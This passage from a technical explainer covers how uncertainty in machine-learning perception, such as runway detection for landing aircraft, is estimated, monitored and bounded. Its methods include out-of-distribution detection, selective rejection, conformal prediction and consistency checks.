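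*Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for entropy. The reduction in entropy equals the information that the new measurement gives about the answer beyond what the existing inputs give. A second camera that always delivers the same picture as the first therefore gives no reduction. *JUCAL* uses the everyday example of a model that is given only the price and size of a house. It can predict little about whether the house will sell within a month, and adding the location helps.

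The guarantee holds on average, but not in every case. In the earlier example, adding a vibration sensor would raise the variance reported during turbulence from 1 to 1.8, which is an improvement because 1.8 is the correct value.

The guarantee also assumes that the network knows the true relation, which it has to learn from data. More inputs mean more to learn from the same examples, so epistemic uncertainty can rise. In a linear model with many more examples than inputs, the estimation error is roughly

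noise variance × number of inputs / number of examples

Suppose 10 inputs leave a noise variance of 4 square pixels, and adding 20 weakly informative inputs lowers it to 3.8. The table gives the noise variance plus the estimation error.

| Training examples | 10 inputs | 30 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 + 0.20 = 4.20 | 3.8 + 0.57 = 4.37 |
| 2,000 | 4 + 0.02 = 4.02 | 3.8 + 0.06 = 3.86 |

The extra inputs help only with more than about 370 examples. For a new sensor, examples are scarce at first, because the old pictures contain no readings from it. Simulation may not supply the missing examples quickly. Forsberg and colleagues noted in 2020 that photorealistic simulators mostly imitated visible-light cameras, and saw a need for physically correct images from other sensors in varied weather.

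Hoarau and colleagues turn this trade-off into a procedure. If conformal prediction leaves only one possible answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the system compares epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It requests more labelled examples if the epistemic uncertainty is larger, and another kind of measurement if the aleatoric uncertainty is larger. This comparison gives a bit of epistemic uncertainty the same weight as a bit of aleatoric uncertainty.

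In one experiment, networks that identified insects from photographs and the place of capture reached 59.0 per cent accuracy after 20,000 training examples, while networks given DNA sequences reached 84.5 per cent after 1,000. Another experiment used hospital records to recognise eight diseases. For four of them, the table shows the share of patients with the disease whom an ensemble identified, first from basic data such as age, weight and blood pressure, then with blood and other laboratory tests added, and finally with microbiological cultures as well.

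| Disease | Basic data (%) | With laboratory tests (%) | With cultures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E. coli infection | 0 | 2 | 40 |
| End-stage kidney disease | 1 | 65 | 64 |
| High blood pressure | 21 | 30 | 27 |
| High blood lipids | 77 | 66 | 67 |

Cultures made a large difference for infections and almost none for kidney disease, so which measurement is useful depends on the question. The drop in accuracy for high blood lipids is consistent with the proof, which applies to a perfect model's average over all patients. With little information, the ensemble probably chose this diagnosis by default and so identified most of the patients who had it. Even with every test, overall accuracy was only about 50 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for guessing.

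### Averaging several sensors

Engineers can also measure the same quantity several times. Suppose k sensors each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging three sensors whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 leaves 0.3 + 0.7/3, or about 53 per cent, of a single sensor's error variance. If the errors were independent, 33 per cent would remain. Adding more sensors shrinks only the second term, so at least 30 per cent of the variance remains however many are used.

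| Number of sensors | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% | 87% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 82% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 30% | 80% |

Repeated pictures from one camera follow the same formula. The shift from the bent mount contributes a variance of 1 to every picture taken that day, and independent noise contributes 0.5, so the correlation between pictures is 1/1.5, or two thirds. Averaging ten pictures lowers the variance from 1.5 to 1.05. Adding a thermometer instead would lower it to 0.5, and adding a thermometer and averaging ten pictures would lower it to 0.05. It is usually better to remove the shared cause before taking more measurements.

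Ten pictures also take about a third of a second to capture at 30 pictures per second, and an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second moves more than 20 metres in that time. The software has to correct for that motion, and an error in the correction affects all ten pictures.

### Visible light and infrared in fog

Combining different kinds of sensor is attractive because their errors share fewer causes. Forsberg and colleagues expect that a landing system for poor visibility will need several kinds, such as visible-light, short-wave infrared and long-wave infrared cameras, because no single kind works in all of snow, fog and heavy rain. But the same bad weather can still degrade two different sensors at once.

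The following error variances, in square pixels, are invented. They are based on an assumed correlation between the cameras' errors of 0.1 in clear air and 0.6 in fog, where the same droplets obscure both cameras' view of the runway.

| Estimate of the corner | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera alone | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| Infrared camera alone | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Equal average of both | 0.55 | 5.05 |
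| Best weighted average | 0.55 | 3.97 |

In clear air, adding the second camera removes almost half of the variance. In fog, weighting the two cameras equally is worse than using infrared alone, and even the best weighting, which gives the visible-light camera only 7 per cent, is hardly better than infrared alone. If the errors in fog were independent, the best weighting would lower the variance to 2.77. A test in clear air would therefore greatly overstate how much the second camera helps in fog, when the aircraft needs it.

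The weights depend on the uncertainty estimates. Suppose the visible-light network remains overconfident and reports a variance of 1 in fog, while the infrared network correctly reports 4. Software that uses both figures and assumes independent errors gives the visible-light camera 80 per cent of the weight. The variance of the result is then about 7.1, much higher than the 4 from the infrared camera alone. Whether two cameras are independent enough to serve as backups for each other is a separate question for the safety case.

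### What nobody can measure in time

Some of the missing information exists, but the system cannot get it in time to act. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour (about 14 metres per second) needs about 21 metres to stop, assuming half a second to react and hard braking. If a child runs out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, a sharper camera on the car does not help, because the van blocks its view until it is too late. Processing the picture 0.1 seconds faster shortens the stopping distance by only 1.4 metres. A camera on a lamp post could have seen the child, so the uncertainty is reducible in principle, but only if someone had already installed that camera and connected it to the car. A maintenance vehicle hidden behind a hangar poses the same problem for a landing aircraft.

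A pedestrian's next move is harder still to predict, because the pedestrian may not have decided yet. Suppose one in ten people waiting at a kerb steps out in the next second. The uncertainty is then 0.47 bits, and knowing each person's position to the centimetre does not reduce it. Now suppose a camera can tell who is looking at a phone. If a fifth of the people are, and 30 per cent of them step out compared with 5 per cent of the others, the average uncertainty falls to 0.41 bits, although it rises to 0.88 bits for the people looking at phones. Waiting one second would remove the uncertainty, but the car would travel 14 metres in that time.

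## Situations nobody foresaw

Ontological uncertainty concerns things that nobody has foreseen, so the network has no output to represent them and the engineers have no plan for them. By contrast, an engineer who knows that a vehicle may be hidden behind a hangar can allow for it.

### Why the estimate can stay low

Gansch and Adee describe two models of their two-planet universe. One uses Newton's laws, and the other counts how often each planet has appeared in each region of space and treats these frequencies as probabilities. More observations make the frequencies more precise, so the second model's epistemic uncertainty falls. If a third planet then pulls the other two off course, both models are wrong, and the earlier observations have only made the second one more confident.

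Bayes' rule shows why further data do not help. For any explanation,

P(explanation | data) = P(data | explanation) × P(explanation) / P(data)

Observations can only shift probability among the explanations a model already includes. If a model allows for only two planets, a third planet has a prior probability of zero, so its posterior probability is also zero whatever the data.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* uses the old example of a turkey that a farmer feeds every morning. After n consecutive feedings, a standard rule gives the next feeding a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 300 days the probability is 99.7 per cent, but the farmer kills the turkey the next morning. A model's error bars are calculated only from what the model includes, so anything it leaves out does not widen them.

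A runway detector can fail in the same way. Airports mark a closed runway with large crosses. Suppose a team trains its detector only on open runways, and nobody on the team thinks of closures. When an aircraft approaches a closed runway, the detector places all four corners within a pixel of their true positions. Its standard deviations are small, the networks in the ensemble agree, and the corners pass the geometric consistency check because a real runway is there. These estimates are right about the quantities they measure, but none of them measures whether the runway is open, and there may be construction machines on it.

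The crosses might disturb the network enough to raise its uncertainty, but the team cannot count on that. Any pilot could have told the team about closed runways. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) argues more generally that nobody can manage this kind of uncertainty from the system's perspective, and that resolving it takes an outside view that draws on other knowledge.

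### Restricting where the system may operate

Engineers can prevent some unforeseen situations by narrowing the operational design domain. If the system may land only in daylight and clear weather, they need not account for fog or for runway lights at night. Restricting it to 50 surveyed airports also excludes unusual markings and wrong coordinates at other airports.

The list of permitted airports also excludes dangers that nobody has thought of, if they occur only at other airports. A list of forbidden conditions cannot do this, because the engineers would have to name each danger first. However, a permitted airport may close a runway even in clear daylight, and the detector could still guide an aircraft to it.

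Each restriction makes the system less useful. Suppose that 70 per cent of landings take place in daylight, 80 per cent of those in clear weather, and half of those at a listed airport. The system would then be allowed to handle only 28 per cent of landings. The excluded landings include many where a pilot would most want help, and limiting the system to a short list of airports defeats Acubed's aim of landing almost anywhere.

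The aircraft must also recognise when it has left the domain. Time and location are easy to check. Conditions such as "clear weather" or "the usual markings" are harder because they describe what is in the image, and checking them may take another network with errors of its own. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. Limits set for the whole aircraft, such as its position, also do not always match the limits on the images the network can handle.

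They therefore distinguish three kinds of monitor. The first checks the operating conditions. If the limit is 3 nautical miles, it would reject an approach from 4, even if the detector works well at that distance. The second checks whether the image resembles the training data, and might reject a desert runway that the operating conditions permit. The third looks for signs that this particular network is about to fail, which can happen on an image that passes the first two checks.

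### How well software detects unfamiliar images

Researchers test monitors for unfamiliar inputs by mixing familiar images with images of things the network never learned. They distinguish near cases, which resemble the familiar images, from far cases, which are obviously different. For a runway detector, a highway would be a near case and a bowl of fruit would be a far one.

The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 50 per cent. A detector can make two mistakes: missing an unfamiliar image or rejecting a familiar one. A second measure, FPR95, is the rate of one of these mistakes when the threshold limits the other to 5 per cent.

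*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested a method based on a model that relates images to text. The table shows some of its results.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near: CIFAR-100 | 91.8 | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far: handwritten digits | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near: CIFAR-10 | 84.2 | 60.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far: handwritten digits | 99.97 | 0.01 |
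| ImageNet | Near: NINCO | 84.2 | 60.9 |
| ImageNet | Far: textures | 96.7 | 18.2 |

The method separates digits from photographs almost perfectly, but on the near cases for ImageNet it makes one of the two mistakes 61 per cent of the time. Near cases are also more dangerous for an aircraft, since a pilot would be unlikely to follow guidance towards something obviously wrong.

A method can also do well on one kind of far image and badly on another. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports ImageNet results in which a measure of distance in feature space beat ordinary softmax probabilities on textures, with an AUROC of 89.8 per cent against 82.4, but did much worse on nature photographs, with 63.7 per cent against 88.4. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a change to the softmax method that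 brought large gains on far images, especially textures, but consistently made it worse on a difficult set of near ones, a loss that an average over all the test sets could hide.

A more accurate network is not always better at detecting unfamiliar images. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) applied 21 detection methods to 56 networks with the same architecture, trained on ImageNet in different ways. No method was best for every network. Detection tended to improve with accuracy up to 76 per cent, the standard network's accuracy, then became slightly worse as accuracy rose further.

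Checking many images together can make a shift easier to detect. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) measures the statistical distance between batches of images and the training data, then converts it into a score. It uses deliberately corrupted images to learn how distance relates to errors. For a network that reads traffic signs, batches of house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1.00, and batches of traffic signs scored at most 0.11. For a network that finds people in everyday photographs, street scenes from another dataset scored 0.43 to 0.47, and familiar images scored at most 0.15. This gap is smaller because the two datasets have much in common. The calibration used batches of 50 images, and an aircraft would fly more than 100 metres while collecting 50 images.

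Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, monitor the features inside a network that looks for runways. They break these features down into 512 recurring patterns. A pattern counts as content if it behaves alike in images from four different sources, as a runway edge should, and as style if it depends on the source, as a colour tint does. Their monitor uses 34 of the patterns, mostly content, to judge whether the network has found enough of a runway to be trusted. The monitor reached an AUROC of 96 per cent on an artificial test set made from *LARD 2.0*.

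This monitor can catch a network's failure to find the runway's features, even when the image lies inside the operational design domain and the members of an ensemble agree. It would probably accept the closed runway, which has all the edges and markings of an open one. Measuring how much an image looks like a runway cannot establish whether the runway is in use.

### Searching for gaps during design

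Engineers can look for missing situations before release by extending the methods they already use to analyse faults. In fault tree analysis, they start with an unwanted event, such as leaving the safe approach path, and work backwards to its causes. They connect the causes with logical gates. An "and" gate means all the causes must occur, and an "or" gate means one is enough. The tree suits parts that either work or fail. It has no natural way to represent a camera that works as designed but is used in a situation its designers left out.

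Gansch and Adee replace the tree with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects and a table gives the probability of each effect for every combination of causes. In their example, a camera classifies objects on the road as cars or pedestrians. The analysts expect 60 per cent of the objects to be cars and 30 per cent to be pedestrians, and reserve the remaining 10 per cent for "unknown" to represent the ontological uncertainty.

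Evidence theory, combined with the diagram, lets an analyst give weight to a set of answers without dividing it between them. With ordinary probabilities, an expert who cannot say whether a sensor will detect a car has to choose a split, such as 50 to 50. In evidence theory, the expert can put the weight on "detected or not detected" as a whole. The belief in an answer is the weight on that answer alone, and its plausibility adds the weight on every larger set that includes it.

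Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, works through a case in which a lidar has to detect a car. The experts' tables lead to these weights:

| Outcome | Weight (%) |
|---|---|
| Detected | 40.0 |
| Not detected | 11.6 |
| Detected or not detected | 16.8 |
| Unknown | 11.6 |
| Detected, not detected or unknown | 20.0 |

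The belief in detection is 40 per cent and its plausibility is 40 + 16.8 + 20 = 76.8 per cent. Adee separates the last two figures because they require different work. The 16.8 per cent is epistemic, so engineers would refine the existing model, for example by measuring how the lidar performs when a car is partly hidden. The 20 per cent includes the unknown outcome, so they may also have to add something to the model.

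The method is weak because some of its numbers are guesses. In Gansch and Adee's example, the analysts assume that 10 per cent of encounters involve an unknown object. The camera reports nothing for 70 per cent of these objects, so it misses an unknown object in 7 per cent of all encounters. Had the analysts assumed 1 per cent, the result would be 0.7 per cent, and they could not use data to decide which guess was better. Adee acknowledges that the ontological part rests purely on experts' guesses, since recorded data do not carry the label "unknown". The tables also grow quickly. An effect with five causes, each with three possible states, needs 243 rows.

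The analysis is more useful as a way to find gaps than to measure them. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, used recordings from lidars on a car to look for causes that the experts had overlooked. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Experts drew a Bayesian network of the conditions that might make the lidar system miss a vehicle, such as reflections or another vehicle in the way.
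2. Software learned the probabilities from most of the recordings, then searched the rest for scenes with too many events that the network considered improbable.
3. Two experts examined those scenes for a possible cause that was missing from the network.
4. The team added the proposed cause and checked whether the number of surprising scenes fell.

Adding traffic density reduced the number of surprising scenes for missed vehicles by about 25 per cent, and the experts accepted it as a cause. Adding whether a vehicle was parked or moving increased the number by 29 per cent, so they rejected it. Distinguishing highways from towns reduced the number by only 4 per cent, which they considered inconclusive because fewer than 1 per cent of the data came from towns. They could not test another candidate, cars carried on a trailer, because nobody had labelled it.

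The experts found no possible new cause in 29 of the 62 surprising scenes they examined for missed vehicles. Those scenes may have been chance events, or the experts may not have thought of the right explanation. Adee and colleagues accept that they cannot show that the list of causes is complete, even after many rounds. Searching recordings also cannot reveal a situation that was never recorded.

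### Watching the system in use

Some situations arise only after engineers have designed the system. Adee notes that e-scooters were not part of road traffic a decade earlier. Other surprises are local, and Adee gives the example of Volvo's self-driving cars, which could not detect kangaroos in Australia because of the way the animals move. Gansch and Adee therefore treat development as a loop that continues after release, in which engineers observe the system in the field, add what they discover to their models and update the system.

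For the closed runway, this requires a source of information other than the detector, such as a pilot who breaks off the landing, because the detector's records would show a normal approach. The team can then collect pictures of crosses, add "closed" to the possible outputs, and check every landing against airport notices. Somebody has to encounter the danger before the team can make these changes, so the early flights need a pilot who can take over.

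Field records also allow an estimate of how often something new will turn up. Good and Turing developed the method while working on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). If n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds of situation seen exactly once, then

P(next observation is of a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose engineers sort 10,000 landings by kind, and 12 kinds appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next landing will be of a new kind is then 12/10,000, or 0.12 per cent, which is about one landing in 830. The estimate comes from leaving each landing out of the record in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 9,999. Only those 12 landings would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

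The count of 12 could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance, which would change the estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error is about 0.61/n in the worst case. For 10,000 landings, this is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, more than six times the estimate. The worst case involves far more rare kinds than these records suggest, so the actual error is probably much smaller.

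More importantly, the method requires independent observations from the same distribution as future ones. If all 10,000 landings took place in summer, the estimate of 0.12 per cent does not apply to winter. If the engineers count pictures instead of landings, each situation appears in hundreds of consecutive pictures and none appears exactly once, so the estimate falls to zero even though the flights are the same.

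The result also depends on what counts as a kind. The estimate is 0 per cent if all landings count as the same kind, and 100 per cent if engineers record so much detail that no two landings match. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports a similar effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting by activity gave 14 kinds, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of the movement gave 78. With each refinement, a larger share of the data belonged to kinds with too few examples. In a second dataset, sorted still more finely, about 95 per cent of the data belonged to kinds seen fewer than five times. Pal and colleagues calculated these shares from observed frequencies, which give an unseen kind a probability of zero, so their results describe rare kinds and not new ones.

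A sensible rule is to put two landings in different categories only if the difference between them could affect the detector or the safety of the landing. But to apply this rule, a team must know which differences matter. A team that has never thought of runway closures would file a landing on a closed runway under "clear day, dry asphalt", where it would not count as new.

The estimate also does not indicate how dangerous the new kinds of situation will be. A freshly painted runway and a runway with an excavator on it each count once. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each kind by the harm it could cause, but nobody can assign a weight to a kind that has not yet been seen.

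### Can anyone know how much remains?

Gansch and Adee want engineers to justify releasing a system partly by arguing that its ontological uncertainty is low enough. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* argues that no formal method can measure this uncertainty. Every calculation starts from a list of variables and categories, so calculating what the list omits would require a longer list, which would have omissions of its own. The paper instead recommends habits such as imagining that the project has failed and asking why, or inviting reviewers to attack it.

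Engineers can lower the uncertainty without measuring it. Once the team knows about the crosses that mark closed runways, those runways are no longer an unforeseen danger, no matter how many others remain. This does not prove that the total number of unforeseen dangers has fallen, because airports may meanwhile introduce new equipment, markings or procedures.

If landings are sorted in a fixed way and the sample is stable, the Good-Turing estimate gives the probability of meeting a new kind. The claim that nobody can ever know the size of this uncertainty is therefore too strong for situations that the records can distinguish. Adee would call this uncertainty epistemic by definition, because an algorithm can quantify it. Records sorted by weather, surface and airport can indicate how often a new combination of these will occur, but they contain no information about a feature that nobody recorded.

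A team that cites the 0.12 per cent to support a release should therefore publish the list of features it used to sort the landings. It should also ask pilots and air traffic controllers who did not help write the list to look for missing features.

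## Rejecting uncertain outputs during operation

A landing system can discard its detector's output when the uncertainty estimate is high and rely on something safer, such as another navigation aid or the pilot. If the estimate is high when the detector is wrong, fewer errors reach the guidance. This can make the system safer without improving the detector, although the sources of error remain.

### Borrowing from hardware diagnostics

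Any chip can fail at random, so engineers have long added mechanisms to electronics that check for failures while the system is running. They also decide in advance how the system will react to a failure. Aravantinos and Schlicht propose using uncertainty estimates as the same kind of check for neural networks.

The first step is to list the dangerous faults, and "false negative" is too vague. The list for a road-traffic detector would have separate entries for a missed pedestrian and a missed bicycle, and for small and larger errors in an object's direction, because these may need different integrity levels. A list for the runway detector might include mistaking a highway for a runway, missing the runway, and placing a corner more than 5 pixels from its true position.

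A fault is either present or absent, so engineers have to set a threshold that turns the continuous uncertainty estimate into a yes-or-no decision. For example, the system might reject any output in which the standard deviation of a corner exceeds 3 pixels. The engineers then run the detector on labelled test images and measure the diagnostic coverage, which is the share of faults the threshold catches.

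Aravantinos and Schlicht consider this count the most promising way to judge an uncertainty estimate for safety purposes, because engineers no longer need to know whether the estimate's value is realistic. An estimate that is three times too large on every image works as well as a correct one if the threshold is also three times as high.

Suppose the detector is wrong on 1 per cent of images and the diagnostic coverage is 90 per cent. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are wrong. The system rejects 90 of these and the other 10 reach the guidance, so the rate of undetected errors is 0.1 per cent. But 100 errors is a small sample, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the coverage runs from about 82 to 95 per cent, and the rate of undetected errors could plausibly be from 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. A more accurate detector makes fewer errors, so measuring its coverage with the same precision takes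 more images.

### The cost of false alarms

The threshold also rejects some correct outputs. In this invented example, if it rejects 5 per cent of the 9,900 correct outputs, there are 495 false alarms in addition to the 90 justified rejections. About 85 per cent of the rejections are then unnecessary, and the system's availability, the share of all outputs it accepts, is 94.2 per cent. A lower threshold catches more errors but rejects more correct outputs.

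| Threshold | Diagnostic coverage | Correct outputs rejected | Undetected errors, share of all outputs | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.5% | 0.50% | 99.0% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 0.10% | 94.2% |
| Low | 99% | 30% | 0.01% | 69.3% |

The low threshold is the safest only if the fallback is reliable enough, so engineers need to know how often the fallback fails before they choose a threshold. Suppose it fails in 1 per cent of the cases where the system needs it. Undetected errors and fallback failures then total 0.51 per cent for the high threshold, 0.16 per cent for the medium one and 0.32 per cent for the low one, so the medium threshold is best. If the fallback fails in only 0.1 per cent of those cases, the low threshold is best, with a total of 0.04 per cent.

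The fallback must also be ready at the moment of rejection. Sicking and colleagues describe a factory where software inspects products and passes doubtful ones to a person, aiming for fewer than 1 in 10,000 products to leave the plant defective. An aircraft, unlike a product, cannot wait for a person to check. At 70 metres per second, it covers 3 nautical miles in about 80 seconds and the last 150 metres in about two. A pilot has time to take over if the rejection comes early, but if it comes late, only a fallback that is already running, such as a second navigation system, can help. The fallback also should not fail for the same reason as the detector. If fog caused the rejection, the pilot may not see the runway any better than the camera does.

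How the rejections are spread over time also matters. At 30 pictures per second, the aircraft moves little more than 2 metres between pictures, so software can fill in for a single rejected output using the last position and the known speed. The pilot may never notice if 5 per cent of outputs are rejected at random moments, but if all the rejections fall in one hazy approach out of twenty, the system is unavailable for that entire landing.

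### A benchmark that counts confident mistakes

Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020) compared uncertainty methods by how well they support this kind of rejection. Fraunhofer's *How to teach an AI to question itself*, an article from the team's institute, explains the two measures they used. Both assume that the system rejects every output whose uncertainty is above the threshold:

- The remaining error rate is the number of accepted wrong outputs divided by the number of all outputs.
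- The remaining accuracy rate is the number of accepted correct outputs divided by the number of all outputs.

With the medium threshold in the table, these rates are 0.1 and 94.05 per cent. Engineers need both rates because a system can reach a remaining error rate of zero by rejecting every output.

The benchmark covered dropout, ensembles, evidential networks and learned confidence, in which a second part of the network learns to predict how reliable the classification is. Ensembles and learned confidence could greatly reduce the remaining error with a moderate loss of correct outputs. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the results favoured ensembles if enough computing power was available and learned confidence if it was not. The ranking was less clear for traffic signs and handwritten digits. It changed with the network's architecture and when the test images differed from the training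 images.

### Rejection when conditions change

Later research has examined rejection under distribution shift more closely. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with perfect rejection, which would discard every wrong output before any correct one. If a detector is right on 90 per cent of images, perfect rejection gives an accuracy of 90/95, or 94.7 per cent, when the system accepts 95 per cent of the outputs, and 100 per cent when it accepts 90 per cent.

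Real systems fall short of this ideal partly because of sources of error such as noise and a model class that is too narrow, and partly because the network ranks the images wrongly, giving some mistakes more confidence than some correct answers. Calibration does little to correct the ranking, because it mostly changes the stated probabilities and not the order of the images. In tests by Rabanser and Papernot, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Ensembles reduced the shortfall most, because averaging several networks changes the order.

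The shortfall widened as the researchers corrupted the CIFAR-10 photographs more heavily. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found a more serious failure with satellite and aerial images. They trained a simple final layer for each task on top of 16 image networks with fixed parameters, then added simulated cloud, motion blur or sensor noise to the test images. As the corruption increased, the benefit of rejecting the least confident 10 per cent of outputs shrank to zero. For the most overconfident networks, rejection even lowered the accuracy of the remaining outputs. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was only 15 per cent, yet the networks remained overconfident.

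Common corrections did not solve this. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, had almost no effect under cloud, and ensembles helped only partly. A Gaussian process roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues tested only networks with fixed parameters, so fully retrained networks might behave differently.

A model's confidence may also stay high when it has less evidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that the confidence of Google's Gemini changed only modestly when the model received a third as many video frames. The paper therefore recommends rules that consider how much evidence the model has, in addition to its confidence. In a landing system, such a rule could reject outputs whenever the camera delivers too few usable pictures.

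A rejection rule trained together with the network can respond more strongly to unusual cases. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) compares such a rule with a width rule, which rejects an output when its predicted range is too wide. On unusual cases from 18 tabular datasets, the trained rule's rejection rate rose by a median of 19.3 percentage points, and the width rule's rose by 4.6. On some datasets, the width rule rejected unusual cases less often than ordinary ones. The tests did not include images. A higher rejection rate is an improvement only if the additional rejected outputs are mostly wrong.

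*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee good answers under every possible shift unless it makes assumptions about the shift or rejects some cases. The experiments with cloud suggest that a network's own confidence is often a poor guide to which cases to reject, so a landing system also needs a separate check for unfamiliar images.

### What an uncertainty wrapper guarantees

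An uncertainty wrapper sorts situations into groups with similar uncertainty and can give a statistical bound on the error rate in each group. Suppose engineers test a detector on 3,000 independent daylight images taken through a dry lens and find no errors. They can state with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate in those conditions is below 0.1 per cent. If they find 6 errors in 300 images taken through a wet lens, the bound for that group is about 3.9 per cent.

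In flight, the wrapper identifies the current group and outputs that group's bound. A system with a limit of 1 per cent would accept outputs when the lens is dry and reject them when it is wet. Suppose the wrapper also estimates a 2 per cent chance that the aircraft is outside the intended conditions. If a cautious engineer counted all such cases as errors, the bound for a dry lens would be 2.1 per cent, and the system would reject those outputs too.

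The guarantee applies to the average over a group. For example, all 6 errors with a wet lens might involve pale runways, and the detector could be wrong most of the time on those runways. The calculation also needs independent test images, so 3,000 pictures of 100 runways provide less evidence than pictures of 3,000 different runways.

Kläs points out that such guarantees hold only if the test data represent the intended conditions and the network operates within them. Estimates based on development data tend to be overconfident, so engineers need to check them on separate data. Even a sound guarantee can stop holding, because in most applications the relation between input and correct answer eventually changes.

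### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. For a range that contains the correct answer with a probability of 90 per cent, engineers could proceed as follows:

1. They take 99 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each image, they divide the error in one coordinate of a runway corner by the standard deviation that the network predicted.
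3. They sort the 99 results by size and take the 90th smallest, which might be 1.8.
4. For each new image, they extend the range 1.8 predicted standard deviations to either side of the predicted coordinate.

If the new image is like one more draw from the same source as the other 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among theirs. The probability that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of their results is therefore at least 90 per cent. This requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the new image with the others would not change the probabilities. Fog in the new image breaks this condition if the engineers used only clear images. Using many pictures of each runway also breaks it, because those pictures resemble one another more than they resemble a picture of a new runway.

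The 90 per cent guarantee is an average over all images. If 90 per cent of landings are on dark asphalt and 10 per cent are on pale concrete, the guarantee still holds when the range contains the corner in 95 per cent of the asphalt landings but only 45 per cent of the concrete ones.

Rejecting outputs can also raise the error rate among the accepted ones above the guaranteed rate. As *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes, a range can be too wide to support a decision, so a system needs the option to decline. But suppose that 100 of 1,000 ranges miss the corner, and 80 of these misses are among the 500 narrowest. A system that accepts only those 500 has an error rate of 16 per cent, although the guarantee of 10 per cent holds for all 1,000. Engineers therefore have to measure the error rate again on the accepted outputs.

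The paper also describes conformal risk control, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues that limits the average size of a loss. For a runway detector, the loss could be the share of the runway outside the predicted box, which never grows as engineers enlarge the box. The loss could also include a penalty for rejection. The limit still applies only to the average loss, and it still requires exchangeable images.

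Aviation needs far higher probabilities than 90 per cent. The procedure above needs at least 99,999 labelled images to produce a range that fails at most once in 100,000 cases. With fewer images, only an infinitely wide range satisfies the guarantee.

### Checking runway corners like satellite signals

Another way to detect a bad measurement is to check whether redundant measurements agree, as a satellite navigation receiver can do when it receives more signals than it needs to calculate its position. Valentin and colleagues apply this idea to the corners of a runway. The four corners provide eight coordinates, two more than are needed to solve for the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and orientation, and this redundancy makes the consistency check possible.

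The software finds the pose that best fits the predicted corners and calculates where the corners should appear from there. It then compares these positions with the network's predictions, taking into account the standard deviation of each coordinate, and adds up the squared differences. If the errors follow the predicted distributions, the chance that the sum exceeds a threshold t is

P(sum > t) = exp(−t/2)

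A false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires a threshold of about 23.

To test the check, the team moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the network's predictions for the validation images. The resulting sums were clearly separate from the normal ones. The test covered one kind of large fault, and smaller faults are harder to detect.

The check depends on good uncertainty estimates. Predicted standard deviations that are too small make ordinary errors look suspicious. The network's standard deviations needed to be about 20 per cent larger, so the sums were 1.44 times too large. With a threshold of 23, that would cause about 34 times as many false alarms as intended. Standard deviations that are too large cause fewer false alarms but let more faults through.

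Valentin and colleagues warn that the check becomes weaker when the errors in the corners are correlated, and fails completely when they are perfectly correlated. For example, if the detector marked a parallel taxiway of the same shape instead of the runway, all four corners would fit an aircraft slightly to one side of its true position. The sum of squared differences would then be small even though the guidance was wrong.

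### Bounding the error that remains

Passing the check does not rule out a fault, so Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate how large the undetected error could be. The protection level for each direction is

protection level = g × λ + k × σ

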